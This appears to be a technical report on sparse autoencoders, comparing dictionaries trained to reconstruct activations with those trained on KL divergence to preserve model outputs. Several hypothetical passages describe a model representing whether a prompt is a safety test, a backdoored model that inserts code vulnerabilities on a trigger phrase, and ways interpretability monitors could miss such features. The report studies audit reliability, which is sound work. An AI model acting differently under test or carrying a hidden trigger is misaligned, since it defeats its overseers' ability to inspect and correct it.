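# Sparse dictionaries trained to reconstruct activations and sparse dictionaries trained to preserve model behavior

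## Sparse dictionaries and the objectives they are trained on

A sparse dictionary is a tool for studying the internal state of a neural network. It rewrites that state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a request for medical advice. The usual form is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the internal state of a larger one. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the mechanisms inside a network to explain and control its behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to decades of work on sparse coding and dates its first use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024.

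An SAE can be trained to make its sum of directions as close as possible to the network's original internal state, which gives a reconstruction-trained dictionary. It can also be trained to keep the network's predictions the same when that sum replaces the original state, which gives a behavior-trained dictionary. A hybrid objective combines the two. The choice of objective matters because a network's internal state contains a good deal that barely affects its next prediction, and some of that may be what a safety researcher wants to find.

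### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers, and after the last one the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in interpretability research, an activation has 768 entries.

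Most language models are transformers, in which each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. The Bau Lab credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing the idea. A direction that one layer adds stays in the sum until a later part of the network adds something that cancels it (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced one case in detail, in which the models write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out.

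Later layers receive all their input through the residual stream, so a researcher can replace the vector at one layer, run the rest of the network and see how the predictions change. Each layer adds its output to the stream, and information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A vector deep in the network can therefore still carry information that no later layer uses.

### Why single neurons mix meanings

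Looking for meaning in single neurons mostly fails. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that is active for unrelated kinds of text like these is called polysemantic.

One proposed cause is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in superposition as representing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction rather than its own neuron. Because there are more directions than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed the effect in very small trained networks, where clean and mixed neurons appeared in the same layer, as they do in real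 models.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a single number stores two yes-or-no features. The first adds 1 when present, and the second subtracts 1. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0, which is also the value when neither is present. If each feature appears independently on one token in a hundred, this happens on one token in ten thousand, so rare features can share a number with few errors.

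Neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. If two features each align with one of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular. Shi and colleagues note that no one has measured how much of the mixing in trained networks comes from superposition and how much from rotation. In either case, the direction is a better unit than the neuron, and the practical problem is to find the directions without knowing them in advance.

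### How an SAE encodes and decodes

Write $a$ for an activation with $n$ entries. The SAE has $M$ latents, its own learned units, with $M$ much larger than $n$. It computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i .$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function). This gives each latent an activation value $z_i$. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction $d_i$ by $z_i$, then adds up the results and a fixed offset to produce the reconstruction $\hat a$. The directions $d_i$ make up the dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE of this kind to extract interpretable units from a one-layer transformer.

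As a two-dimensional example, let $a = (-1, 2)$, and let the dictionary hold three directions of length one, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. The rows of the encoder matrix are the same three directions, and all biases are zero. Before ReLU, the encoder's values are −1, 2.2 and −1. ReLU turns them into $z = (0, 2.2, 0)$, so only the second latent is active. The reconstruction is $2.2 \times (-0.6, 0.8) = (-1.32, 1.76)$, which leaves an error of $(0.32, 0.24)$. The squared error is $0.32^2 + 0.24^2 = 0.16$.

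A latent is a candidate feature, where "feature" means a property the network represents. The equations do not guarantee that a latent matches a feature. A latent can merge two features, capture only part of one, or correspond to nothing the network uses.

### Keeping few latents active

If an SAE with more latents than input dimensions were trained only on reconstruction, it could copy its input using many latents at once, and the latents would not need to mean anything. Training therefore has to limit L0, the average number of latents active on a token. L0 is hard to minimize directly because it is a count. A tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change it, so it gives gradient descent no useful gradient.

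The oldest remedy is the L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ to the loss. It does give a gradient, but it penalizes the size of each activation value as well as the latent being on. In the example above with $\lambda = 0.4$, the squared error of 0.16 and the penalty of 0.88 add up to 1.04 at $z_2 = 2.2$. At $z_2 = 2.0$ the error rises to 0.20 but the penalty falls to 0.80, for a total of 1.00. Training therefore settles below the value that reconstructs best, an effect called shrinkage. Training can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the activation values and doubling the lengths of the directions. To prevent this, SAEs with an L1 penalty usually fix every direction at length one.

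Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest raw results on each token and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduce JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. It leaves raw results above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw 0.3 becomes 0 and a raw 2.2 stays 2.2, so JumpReLU removes weak false activations without shrinking strong ones.

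JumpReLU SAEs penalize L0 directly, even though it provides no useful gradient. The loss on a single activation jumps when a threshold crosses a pre-activation, but the average loss over many activations changes smoothly, at a rate that depends on how many pre-activations lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that rate from the examples whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold.

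Large dictionaries also have dead latents, which stop activating during training and never start again. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, partly by adding a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones fail to reconstruct.

### Measuring a copy

Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over the data. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation, which makes values from different layers easier to compare.

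The behavioral measures require running the network twice, once untouched and once with $\hat a$ in place of $a$. Call the two output distributions $y$ and $\hat y$. The KL divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) = \sum_t \hat y_t \ln \frac{\hat y_t}{y_t},$$

where $t$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they part. It is not symmetric; the order here follows the notation of the papers below.

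Extending the example shows how KL divergence differs from squared error. Suppose the rest of the network computes a score $s$ from the activation and chooses between two next tokens, giving token A the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and token B the remainder. If the score is $-0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2$, the original and the copy both yield 2.2, so the predictions are identical and the KL divergence is 0. If the score is $4a_1 + 3a_2$, the original yields 2 and the copy yields 0, so the probability of A drops from 0.88 to 0.50 and the KL divergence is 0.43. The squared error is 0.16 in both cases, but the KL divergence differs because only the second score changes along the direction in which the copy is wrong.

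The cross-entropy increase compares the network's predictions with the text instead of with its original predictions. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. In the second case above, if A came next, cross-entropy rises from 0.127 to 0.693, an increase of 0.566. If B came next, it falls, because the damaged network gave B a higher probability. KL divergence is positive in both cases because the predictions changed. Averaging over a large body of text smooths this out, but the cross-entropy increase still measures how much worse the network predicts the text, not how much its predictions changed.

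Some papers convert the increase in cross-entropy into a percentage of "loss recovered", where setting the activation to zero scores 0% and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%. These percentages make dictionaries look better than they are. The 16-million-latent dictionary scored 98.2%, but Gao and colleagues calculate that GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

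### Four objectives side by side

The table gives the loss for each objective but leaves out the means of enforcing sparsity, which each also needs. The SAE sits at layer $l$ of a network with $L$ layers, and the network's weights stay frozen during training.

| Objective | Loss, apart from sparsity | What a training step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error at one layer | $\lVert a^{(l)} - \hat a^{(l)} \rVert^2$ | Activations from layer $l$, which can come from storage |
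| KL on the output | $\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y)$ | One run of the original network, one run with the copy inserted, and a backward pass from the output to the SAE |
| KL plus squared error at later layers | $\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \frac{\beta}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert^2$ | The same, plus the activations of the later layers from both runs |
| KL plus squared error at the same layer | $\frac{1}{2}\left( \lVert a^{(l)} - \hat a^{(l)} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) \right)$ | The same as for KL on the output |

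The first row is the standard recipe. The second and third come from *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), which calls the first kind of training "local" and the other two "end-to-end". Braun and colleagues added the later-layer terms because a reconstruction trained with KL alone might produce the right output through the wrong computation, for instance by exploiting a transformation in some later layer that the network normally uses for another purpose. The added terms penalize this by requiring the later activations to match as well. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that these terms may also push the dictionary back toward features that matter less for the output.

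The loss in the fourth row comes from *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025). Squared error and KL divergence differ greatly in scale, with ratios between 50 and 1,000 in Karvonen's runs. The factor $\alpha$ is the squared error divided by the KL divergence, recomputed on every batch so that both terms carry equal weight. Karvonen uses this loss only in a short final stage, after ordinary training on squared error. Karvonen calls both hybrids "KL+MSE", which can mislead because Braun and colleagues' version has no squared-error term at the SAE's own layer.

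Training dictionaries on a loss that includes the model's output takes much more compute than training them on squared error. For squared error, a researcher can run the network once up to layer $l$, store and shuffle the activations, and train any number of dictionaries on them. When the loss includes the output, the network has to run to the end, on whole passages in their original order, and separately for each dictionary, since each produces its own reconstruction. In Karvonen's example with six SAEs at a middle layer, the additional passes multiply the compute by 4, running the network to the end multiplies it by 2, and running it separately for each SAE multiplies it by 6. The total is up to 48 times the compute for collecting activations.

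### The complaint about squared error, and the worry about its replacement

Squared error weights a direction by how much it varies across the data. Braun and colleagues call minimizing it the wrong goal, since a feature's weight in the squared error may have little to do with its importance for the network's performance. This mismatch would be harmless if activations consisted of a small, fixed set of features, because the dictionary would have room for them all. In practice, a larger and sparser dictionary tends to split one feature into several narrower ones, each covering a smaller slice of the text. In the limit, every data point could have its own latent. Such a dictionary would reconstruct activations very accurately, but it would describe the dataset and contain little information about the network's computation. Braun and colleagues also cite Marks and colleagues, who traced causal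 effects through SAEs and found that a significant share passed through the reconstruction error, the part of the activation the latents had missed.

Training on the output is meant to fix this, and on GPT-2 small it let dictionaries preserve the same performance with fewer than half as many active latents. The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, since preserved performance used to be a test of SAEs and tests tend to stop working once they become targets. Braun and colleagues reply that a good explanation of a network ought to account for its performance, so one may as well optimize for that. This seems right to a point, but performance depends on the text used to measure it. They define a functionally important feature by reference to behavior "on the training distribution", and they count it as an advantage that a dictionary can "clear out" features that don't contribute to behavior on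 that distribution.

Safety audits often look for information that does not show in a model's ordinary output, such as whether the model registers that it is being tested or represents a fact it never states. If such information is in the activation but has no effect on the next token, a dictionary trained on KL divergence alone can drop it without increasing its training loss. The reconstruction may then look complete by every behavioral measure and still lack the information the audit was looking for.

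However, some of what can be decoded from an activation may not deserve a latent. Shi and colleagues review a theoretical result by Hänni and colleagues showing that the AND of every pair of inputs can be approximately read from suitable one-layer networks with random weights, which were never trained to compute anything. Some of what is decodable from a real model is presumably a similar by-product, and Braun and colleagues' original complaint would apply to a dictionary that used latents to represent it. The disagreement is therefore about how to distinguish by-products from information the network could use under other conditions, which can't be done from its output on the training text.

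### Causally quiet features

A feature is causally quiet if removing it barely changes the network's output on the training text. A feature might be quiet for four reasons, which call for different remedies. The examples below are hypothetical.

An *unread* feature is present in the activation, but later layers do not use it on the training text. Suppose a direction in the middle of a model separates prompts that look like safety tests from prompts that look like real use, and deleting it does not change any of the model's predictions on web text. An auditor would still want to know that the model represents this difference.

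A *dormant* feature does not fire on the SAE's training text, but would change the model's behavior if it did. The standard worry is a backdoor, such as a model that writes secure code unless a particular phrase appears in the prompt, in which case it inserts a vulnerability. If the training text doesn't contain that phrase, it gives the SAE no evidence of the feature that detects it.

Rare features may matter a great deal when they fire, but they fire too seldom to affect the average loss much. Suppose a feature for nerve-agent synthesis is active on one token in a million, and leaving it out of the reconstruction adds 2 to the KL divergence each time. Its omission adds 0.000002 to the average loss. Leaving out a common feature that adds only 0.001 on one token in a hundred raises the average by 0.00001, five times as much.

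A *backed-up* feature has a real effect, but another part of the network can produce that effect when the feature is absent. For example, two directions might both mark a request as harmful, with later layers refusing when either one is present. The model still refuses if only one direction is removed, so each looks unimportant by itself, although the refusal depends on the pair. When an SAE replaces the whole residual stream at some layer, the backup must be in that same activation, or later layers must be able to rebuild it from what the activation contains.

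Removing one feature and measuring the output cannot distinguish these cases. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Gurnee and colleagues in which deleting a neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may have had backups, or it may have relied on that neuron less. Deleting several candidates together would help decide between these explanations. An unread feature needs a different test, on text where its information should matter, and a dormant feature can't be tested until someone finds its trigger.

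## Theory: what each objective can afford to leave out

Whether a dictionary keeps a causally quiet feature depends on how much the training loss rises when the feature is missing and how heavily the sparsity term penalizes an active latent. The approximation for the KL divergence below comes from published work, but the test built on it, the worked numbers and the predictions for each kind of quiet feature are this report's own derivations. These derivations assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which real training may not do.

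### The cost of omitting one feature

Suppose an activation contains a feature of strength $f$ along a unit vector $d$, and the dictionary leaves out this feature but reproduces everything else perfectly. The error then has length $f$, so the squared error is $f^2$ each time the feature fires, regardless of the direction of $d$.

The KL divergence depends on what the rest of the network does with the error. The network ends by computing a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the error is small, the logits change by about $-fJd$, where the matrix $J$ holds the rate at which each logit changes with each entry of the activation. The divergence is then

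$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f^2\, d^\top F d, \qquad F = J^\top\!\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) J,$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives this for a single direction. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove the general form for use in steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence makes no difference at this level of accuracy.

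$F$ is the Fisher information of the output, pulled back to the activation, and it measures how sensitive the predictions are to a small step in any direction. For a unit step along $d$, $d^\top F d$ is the variance of the resulting logit changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. If a step raises every logit equally, the variance is zero and the predictions stay the same. The variance is also close to zero when a step affects only very unlikely tokens. It is large when the step changes the logits of likely tokens relative to one another. Because attention carries information forward, the full measure also includes the effect on predictions at later tokens. A feature that does nothing for the next token but helps predict a word fifty tokens later therefore still counts.

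In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) perturbed activations in GPT-2 and found that the effect on the prediction loss could vary a thousandfold depending on the direction of the perturbation.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) gives a further reason to distrust $f^2$. Stretching a direction to twice its length and adjusting the later weights to compensate leaves every prediction the same. The squared error from omitting the feature quadruples, but the KL divergence from omitting it does not change. This is a good argument against judging a feature's importance by its size, but it does not justify discarding unread features, because stretching the direction also preserves the information in it.

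### Where the approximation fails

The formula is an approximation that holds for small errors. In the earlier two-token example, a reconstruction error lowered the probability of token A from 0.88 to 0.50. The exact KL divergence was 0.43, but the formula gives 0.21. With an error one tenth as large, the formula gives 0.0021 and the exact value is 0.0023.

Omitting a whole feature is not always a small error, so the formula needs to be tested on features of realistic size. Picozzi set single SAE latents to zero in Pythia-410M in 303 interventions. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the exact KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for activation size alone. Squared error and KL would therefore rank most of these latents similarly. However, the test covered only 57 latents from one dictionary and could not include features that the dictionary had failed to learn. If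 faint but influential features are missing from such dictionaries, the test would understate how much the two measures differ.

The formula also becomes less accurate as interventions grow. Picozzi used $F$ to predict how much less a carefully chosen steering direction would disturb the output than an ordinary one. The measured advantage was 92% of the prediction for the smallest interventions and 76% for interventions ten times as large.

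Overlapping features cause a different problem, because their costs do not simply add. If a dictionary omits two features with strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$, the approximate KL cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(f_1^2\, d_1^\top F d_1 + f_2^2\, d_2^\top F d_2 + 2 f_1 f_2\, d_1^\top F d_2\right).$$

The last term can be positive or negative. If both features raise the same logit by the same amount, omitting both increases the KL loss four times as much as omitting one. If one raises the logit and the other lowers it equally, omitting both adds no loss, even though the network uses both. A dictionary trained on KL alone could therefore drop a feature that promotes a refusal together with one that suppresses it, if they balance on the training text. Squared error has no such cancellation when the features' directions are perpendicular. When they are not, an active latent for one feature can reconstruct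 part of the other, which reduces the error from leaving the other out.

### When a feature is worth a latent

Suppose the sparsity term adds a fixed penalty for each active latent. Training on squared error should keep a feature if $f^2$ exceeds the penalty, and training on KL should keep it if $\tfrac{1}{2} f^2 d^\top F d$ does. The penalties differ because the two losses have different scales. The table applies these conditions to a strong feature that later layers do not use and a weak one that they do.

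| | Strong, unread feature | Faint, read feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strength $f$ | 10 | 1 |
| Sensitivity $d^\top F d$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Squared error saved by keeping it | 100 | 1 |
| Kept under squared error at a price of 4 | Yes | No |
| KL divergence saved by keeping it | 0 | 0.1 |
| Kept under KL at a price of 0.05 | No | Yes |

Each dictionary keeps the feature the other omits, but the reconstruction-trained dictionary's omission is easier to repair. Lowering the sparsity penalty under squared error to 0.9 brings back the faint feature, along with every other feature stronger than about 0.95, so L0 may rise a lot. Under KL, no positive penalty brings back the unread feature. A larger reconstruction-trained dictionary with more active latents can recover what a smaller one missed, but the behavior objective doesn't reward representing a feature with no effect, even in a larger dictionary.

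Keeping a feature lowers the hybrid loss with squared error at the same layer by $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(f^2 + \alpha \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} f^2 d^\top F d\right)$. With $\alpha = 100$, which is within the range of Karvonen's runs, the reduction is 50 for the strong feature and 5.5 for the faint one. Both exceed the matching penalty per latent, which is 2 rather than 4 because this loss halves the squared error. The dictionary therefore keeps both features, using two latents where each of the other dictionaries used one. If it could use only one latent, it would keep the strong unread feature unless $\alpha$ exceeded 990.

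### Frequency and the number of latents

How often a feature fires doesn't affect this test. If it fires on a fraction $r$ of tokens, keeping it under squared error lowers the average loss by $rf^2$ and raises the average sparsity penalty by $r$ times the penalty per firing, so $r$ cancels. With unlimited latents, a feature that fires on one in a million tokens would have to pass the same test as one that fires on one in ten.

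Real dictionaries have a fixed number of latents, so representing one feature can mean leaving out another. The net benefit of giving a feature a latent is $r$ times the difference between the reduction in loss and the sparsity penalty each time the feature fires, so the firing rate matters again. The rare nerve-agent feature from the earlier example can therefore pass the test and still be left out in favor of a common feature that reduces the loss much less each time it fires.

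Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, reach the same result for squared error. In their simplest model, every feature is either on or off with equal strength, and the dictionary learns features in decreasing order of frequency. Rare features can fare even worse when a common feature varies continuously, such as position on a circle, because the dictionary can keep reducing its loss by covering the circle with more and more narrow latents. In one simulation with a single continuous feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. When they varied the distance from the center as well as the angle, their SAEs soon stopped adding latents.

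The argument also applies to KL as long as the increases in KL from omitting different features are roughly additive. Training on KL should waste fewer latents on a circle if the network's predictions depend only on the rough position along it.

A rare feature that gets a latent in one training run may not get one in the next. *Position* (2025) reports that how reliably a feature recurs across runs depends on its frequency and on how much of the dictionary's capacity is available to it. The paper argues that interpretability research should prioritize features that do recur.

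### Predictions for quiet features

The table shows what this reasoning implies for each of the four kinds of quiet feature. A feature can have a backup in the same activation or in later layers, so these cases need separate rows.

| Feature | Squared error | KL alone | KL and squared error at the same layer | KL and squared error at later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread | Kept if strong | Dropped | Kept if strong | Kept if strong, unless later layers erase it |
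| Dormant | Not learned | Not learned | Not learned | Not learned |
| Rare | Neglected, least if strong | Neglected, least if influential | Neglected, least if strong or influential | Neglected, least if strong or influential |
| Backed up in the same activation | Both copies kept if strong | One copy kept | Both copies kept if strong | Both copies kept if the difference persists |
| Backed up by later layers | Kept if strong | Dropped if the compensation is nearly complete | Kept if strong | Kept if the error or the compensation shows at later layers |

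Surprisingly, the hybrid with squared error at later layers should keep *unread* features. Braun and colleagues expected it to drop some features that do not affect behavior, because it has no squared-error term at the SAE's own layer. But if no later layer reads a direction in the residual stream, that direction can't trigger anything that cancels it, so omitting it leaves a full-size error in every later activation. In a network with $L = 12$ and the SAE at layer 6, omitting a feature with $f = 10$ adds about $83\beta$ to the loss. Even with $\beta = 0.01$, that is 0.83, far above the penalty of 0.05 for keeping the feature.

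This hybrid should therefore drop a feature that no later layer reads only if the weighted error from omitting it is smaller than the sparsity penalty for keeping it. It can also drop a feature that a later layer reads only to erase it. Braun and colleagues found one direction of low importance that this hybrid omitted and a dictionary trained on squared error preserved, so at least one of these cases can occur in practice.

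A *dormant* feature never fires on the training text, so $r = 0$ and a latent for it would not reduce any of the four losses. An existing latent might still respond to a dormant feature whose direction resembles that of a feature the dictionary has learned.

KL has an advantage over squared error for *rare* features that are faint but have a large effect. The nerve-agent feature adds 2 to the KL divergence whenever the dictionary omits it. If its strength is only 1, it easily passes the KL test but fails the squared-error test when the penalty is 4, so a dictionary trained on squared error would leave it out even with unlimited latents.

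The earlier pair of directions, each of which can make the model refuse, is an example of a feature *backed up* in the same activation. Omitting one direction does not increase the KL divergence, but suppose that omitting both increases it by 0.5. With a penalty of 0.05 per active feature, the loss is lowest when the dictionary keeps one and omits the other. The dictionary would then contain only one of the network's two causes of refusal, and which one might depend on the random seed. If a small change to either direction has no effect, the approximation with $F$ predicts no increase in KL divergence even when both are omitted. Training avoids this error because it uses the exact KL divergence.

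Later layers can also compensate for an omitted feature. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated (disabled) one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation across several models, but it was noisy and incomplete. When later layers compensate for an omitted feature, KL understates that feature's importance.

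Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that much of this apparent repair comes from a response that is present even when nothing is disabled. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the evidence for an answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.4. Disabling the first neuron removes both the 1 and the 0.4, so the evidence falls by only 0.6. The later neuron appears to have repaired the damage, but it has only stopped opposing a signal that is gone. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of such signals in four language models that judged statements true or false. Of the 81 later directions they could test, 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion, and 52 of these opposed the signal. On a second task, in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test also responded in proportion, and all seven opposed the signal.

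If compensation works this way, $F$ already includes it, because $J$ measures the net effect across all paths through the network. If a feature's net effect is 0.6 of its direct effect, leaving it out causes only 0.36 times the KL divergence it would cause without the opposing neuron. A backup that switches on only after the original disappears would not show up in $F$, since a small change would not trigger it. The evidence for proportional compensation comes from only two tasks, and on the true-or-false task Ahmad and colleagues tested only directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out such backups elsewhere.

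### Why matching the output leaves the dictionary undetermined

If the squared error is zero, the reconstruction must equal the activation, though different sets of latents can add up to that same vector. A reconstruction can differ from the activation and still have zero KL divergence.

*Unused directions* are one reason. If no later layer reads a vector, adding it to a reconstruction leaves the output the same. Wang and colleagues find the same in steering, where the best intervention is not unique because one can add any direction to which $F$ assigns zero. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), a study of how SAE performance scales across layers, describes such directions as locally indistinguishable in their effect on predictions. In a dictionary trained on KL, a latent's direction may therefore contain an arbitrary unread part, because the objective does not constrain it. The boundary between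 read and unread directions is gradual. Picozzi found that, near the output, sensitivity falls roughly in inverse proportion to a direction's rank, so many directions have small effects rather than none.

*Normalization* also allows the length of a reconstruction to vary. Before each part of a transformer reads the residual stream, it usually rescales the vector to a standard size. The vectors $(-1, 2)$ and $(-2, 4)$ become identical after this step, so the next part computes the same result from both. At the end of the network, where nothing else is added to the stream before the output, doubling a reconstruction leaves the output unchanged. Earlier on, doubling preserves the output only approximately, because later parts add to the stream. If the next part adds $(1, 0)$, the vectors become $(0, 2)$ and $(-1, 4)$, which no longer point in the same direction.

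Normalization also means that dropping a strong unread feature can change the output. Suppose the unread part of an activation has length 10 and the read part, perpendicular to it, has length 5. Dropping the unread part shortens the vector from 11.2 to 5, which more than doubles the size of the read part after normalization. A dictionary can correct this by shrinking the read part or by adding a vector of the right length in any unread direction. A dictionary trained on KL alone has to get the length right, but it doesn't have to recover the lost information.

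*Alternative routes* through later layers are the least obvious source of freedom. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies them in activation patching, where a researcher copies part of an activation from one prompt into the run on another. If the output changes as expected, the copied part seems to carry the relevant information.

Makelov and colleagues show how this inference can fail. Suppose an activation with two entries is $(2, 0)$ on prompt A and $(0, 0)$ on prompt B. The first entry has no effect on later layers, but the second would change the output if it were not zero. Copying A's whole activation into B has no effect, because only the first entry changes. Copying only the component along the diagonal, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, makes B's activation $(1, 1)$, and the nonzero second entry changes the output. The diagonal direction appears to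 carry the information, but the patch has activated a dormant pathway that the network did not use on either prompt.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of the illusion in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. Using gradient descent, they found a direction in one MLP layer (which processes each token separately) that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had concluded that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that patching in the residual stream, where most of the SAEs discussed here operate, is less prone to the problem. Critics reject the label "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about distributed representations.

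An SAE trained on KL could make a similar substitution. Its encoder could detect a feature through an unread direction that usually accompanies it, and its decoder could write a different direction that produces the right output through a dormant pathway. The latent would fire on the expected text and preserve the predictions, but it would misrepresent how the network makes them. Olmo and colleagues cite a related hypothesis by Lee and Heimersheim, that behavior-trained dictionaries do well by using parts of activation space that the network's activations do not normally occupy. This freedom would also explain why Braun and colleagues got quite different latents from different random seeds when they trained on KL alone. The hybrid with squared error at later layers penalizes these substitutions when they change the activations there, and squared error at the same layer penalizes them more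 directly.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show how much the choice of objective matters in distributed alignment search, a related method that learns which direction to patch. Its loss usually rewards a larger effect on the output, and on one benchmark the method typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the others together have an opposing effect. When they changed the loss to target the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

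KL divergence is also measured against a fixed target, the original output, so minimizing it does not favor exaggeration overall. Individual latents could still have exaggerated effects if others cancel them. A large effect from a single latent is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that latent's direction.

### What the sparsity term costs

Some faults, such as *shrinkage*, come from the sparsity term and can occur under any of the four losses. The amount of shrinkage depends on the loss. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of activation value, squared error training gives the latent a best value of $f - \lambda/2$, so all features shrink by the same amount. Under the approximate KL loss, the best value is $f - \lambda/(d^\top F d)$, so features with lower sensitivity $d^\top F d$ shrink more. With $\lambda = 0.05$, a feature of strength 1 shrinks to 0.75 if its sensitivity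 is 0.2 and disappears if its sensitivity is 0.05. KL training can also shrink all latents together where normalization keeps rescaling from changing the KL loss much. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this pressure to shrink.

*Feature splitting* replaces a general feature with several specific ones. *Tree SAE* (2026), which introduces a hierarchical dictionary, gives the example of separate latents for commas and question marks with no latent for punctuation in general. A dictionary with a general latent and two specific ones needs two active latents on a comma, whereas the split dictionary needs one. Squared error encourages splitting wherever the finer distinction appears in the activation, while KL should encourage it only where the distinction changes the predictions.

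Sparsity can also favor *composed features*, such as one latent for red squares instead of separate latents for red and square. With one color and one shape present, the composed version needs one active latent and the separate version needs two. With three colors and three shapes present in every combination, the composed version needs nine and the separate version needs six. These counts don't establish which version the network uses. Defenders of the LessWrong essay *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argue in its discussion that an SAE trained on one layer's activations cannot determine this. Training on KL doesn't determine it either, since both versions can produce the same reconstruction and therefore the same output.

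*Feature absorption* causes a general latent to stay off on some inputs that contain its feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves that this lowers the sparsity loss when one feature occurs only together with another. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for female names and another for "Lily". Without absorption, both are active on "Lily". With full absorption, the "Lily" latent also writes the direction for female names, and the general latent stays off. If the two directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the reconstruction is the same, but L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$.

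Absorption leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so neither squared error nor KL penalizes it, at the same layer or at later ones. A latent for harmful requests could fail to activate on requests about nerve agents if the dictionary has a separate latent for those. An auditor who monitored only the general latent would miss those requests.

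## Experiments in small models whose true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so a researcher who finds a latent for French text cannot look up whether the network represents French in that direction, or which features the dictionary missed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that researchers can compute an SAE's true quality only on synthetic models, where they choose the features themselves. They can compare each true direction with the closest latent, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the synthetic model also computes an output from the features, they can change a latent and see whether the output changes as it should.

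### Strength and computational role

As derived earlier, squared error favors strong features over faint ones, even when the network uses both. This matters more if trained networks represent equally useful features at very different strengths. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that they often do.

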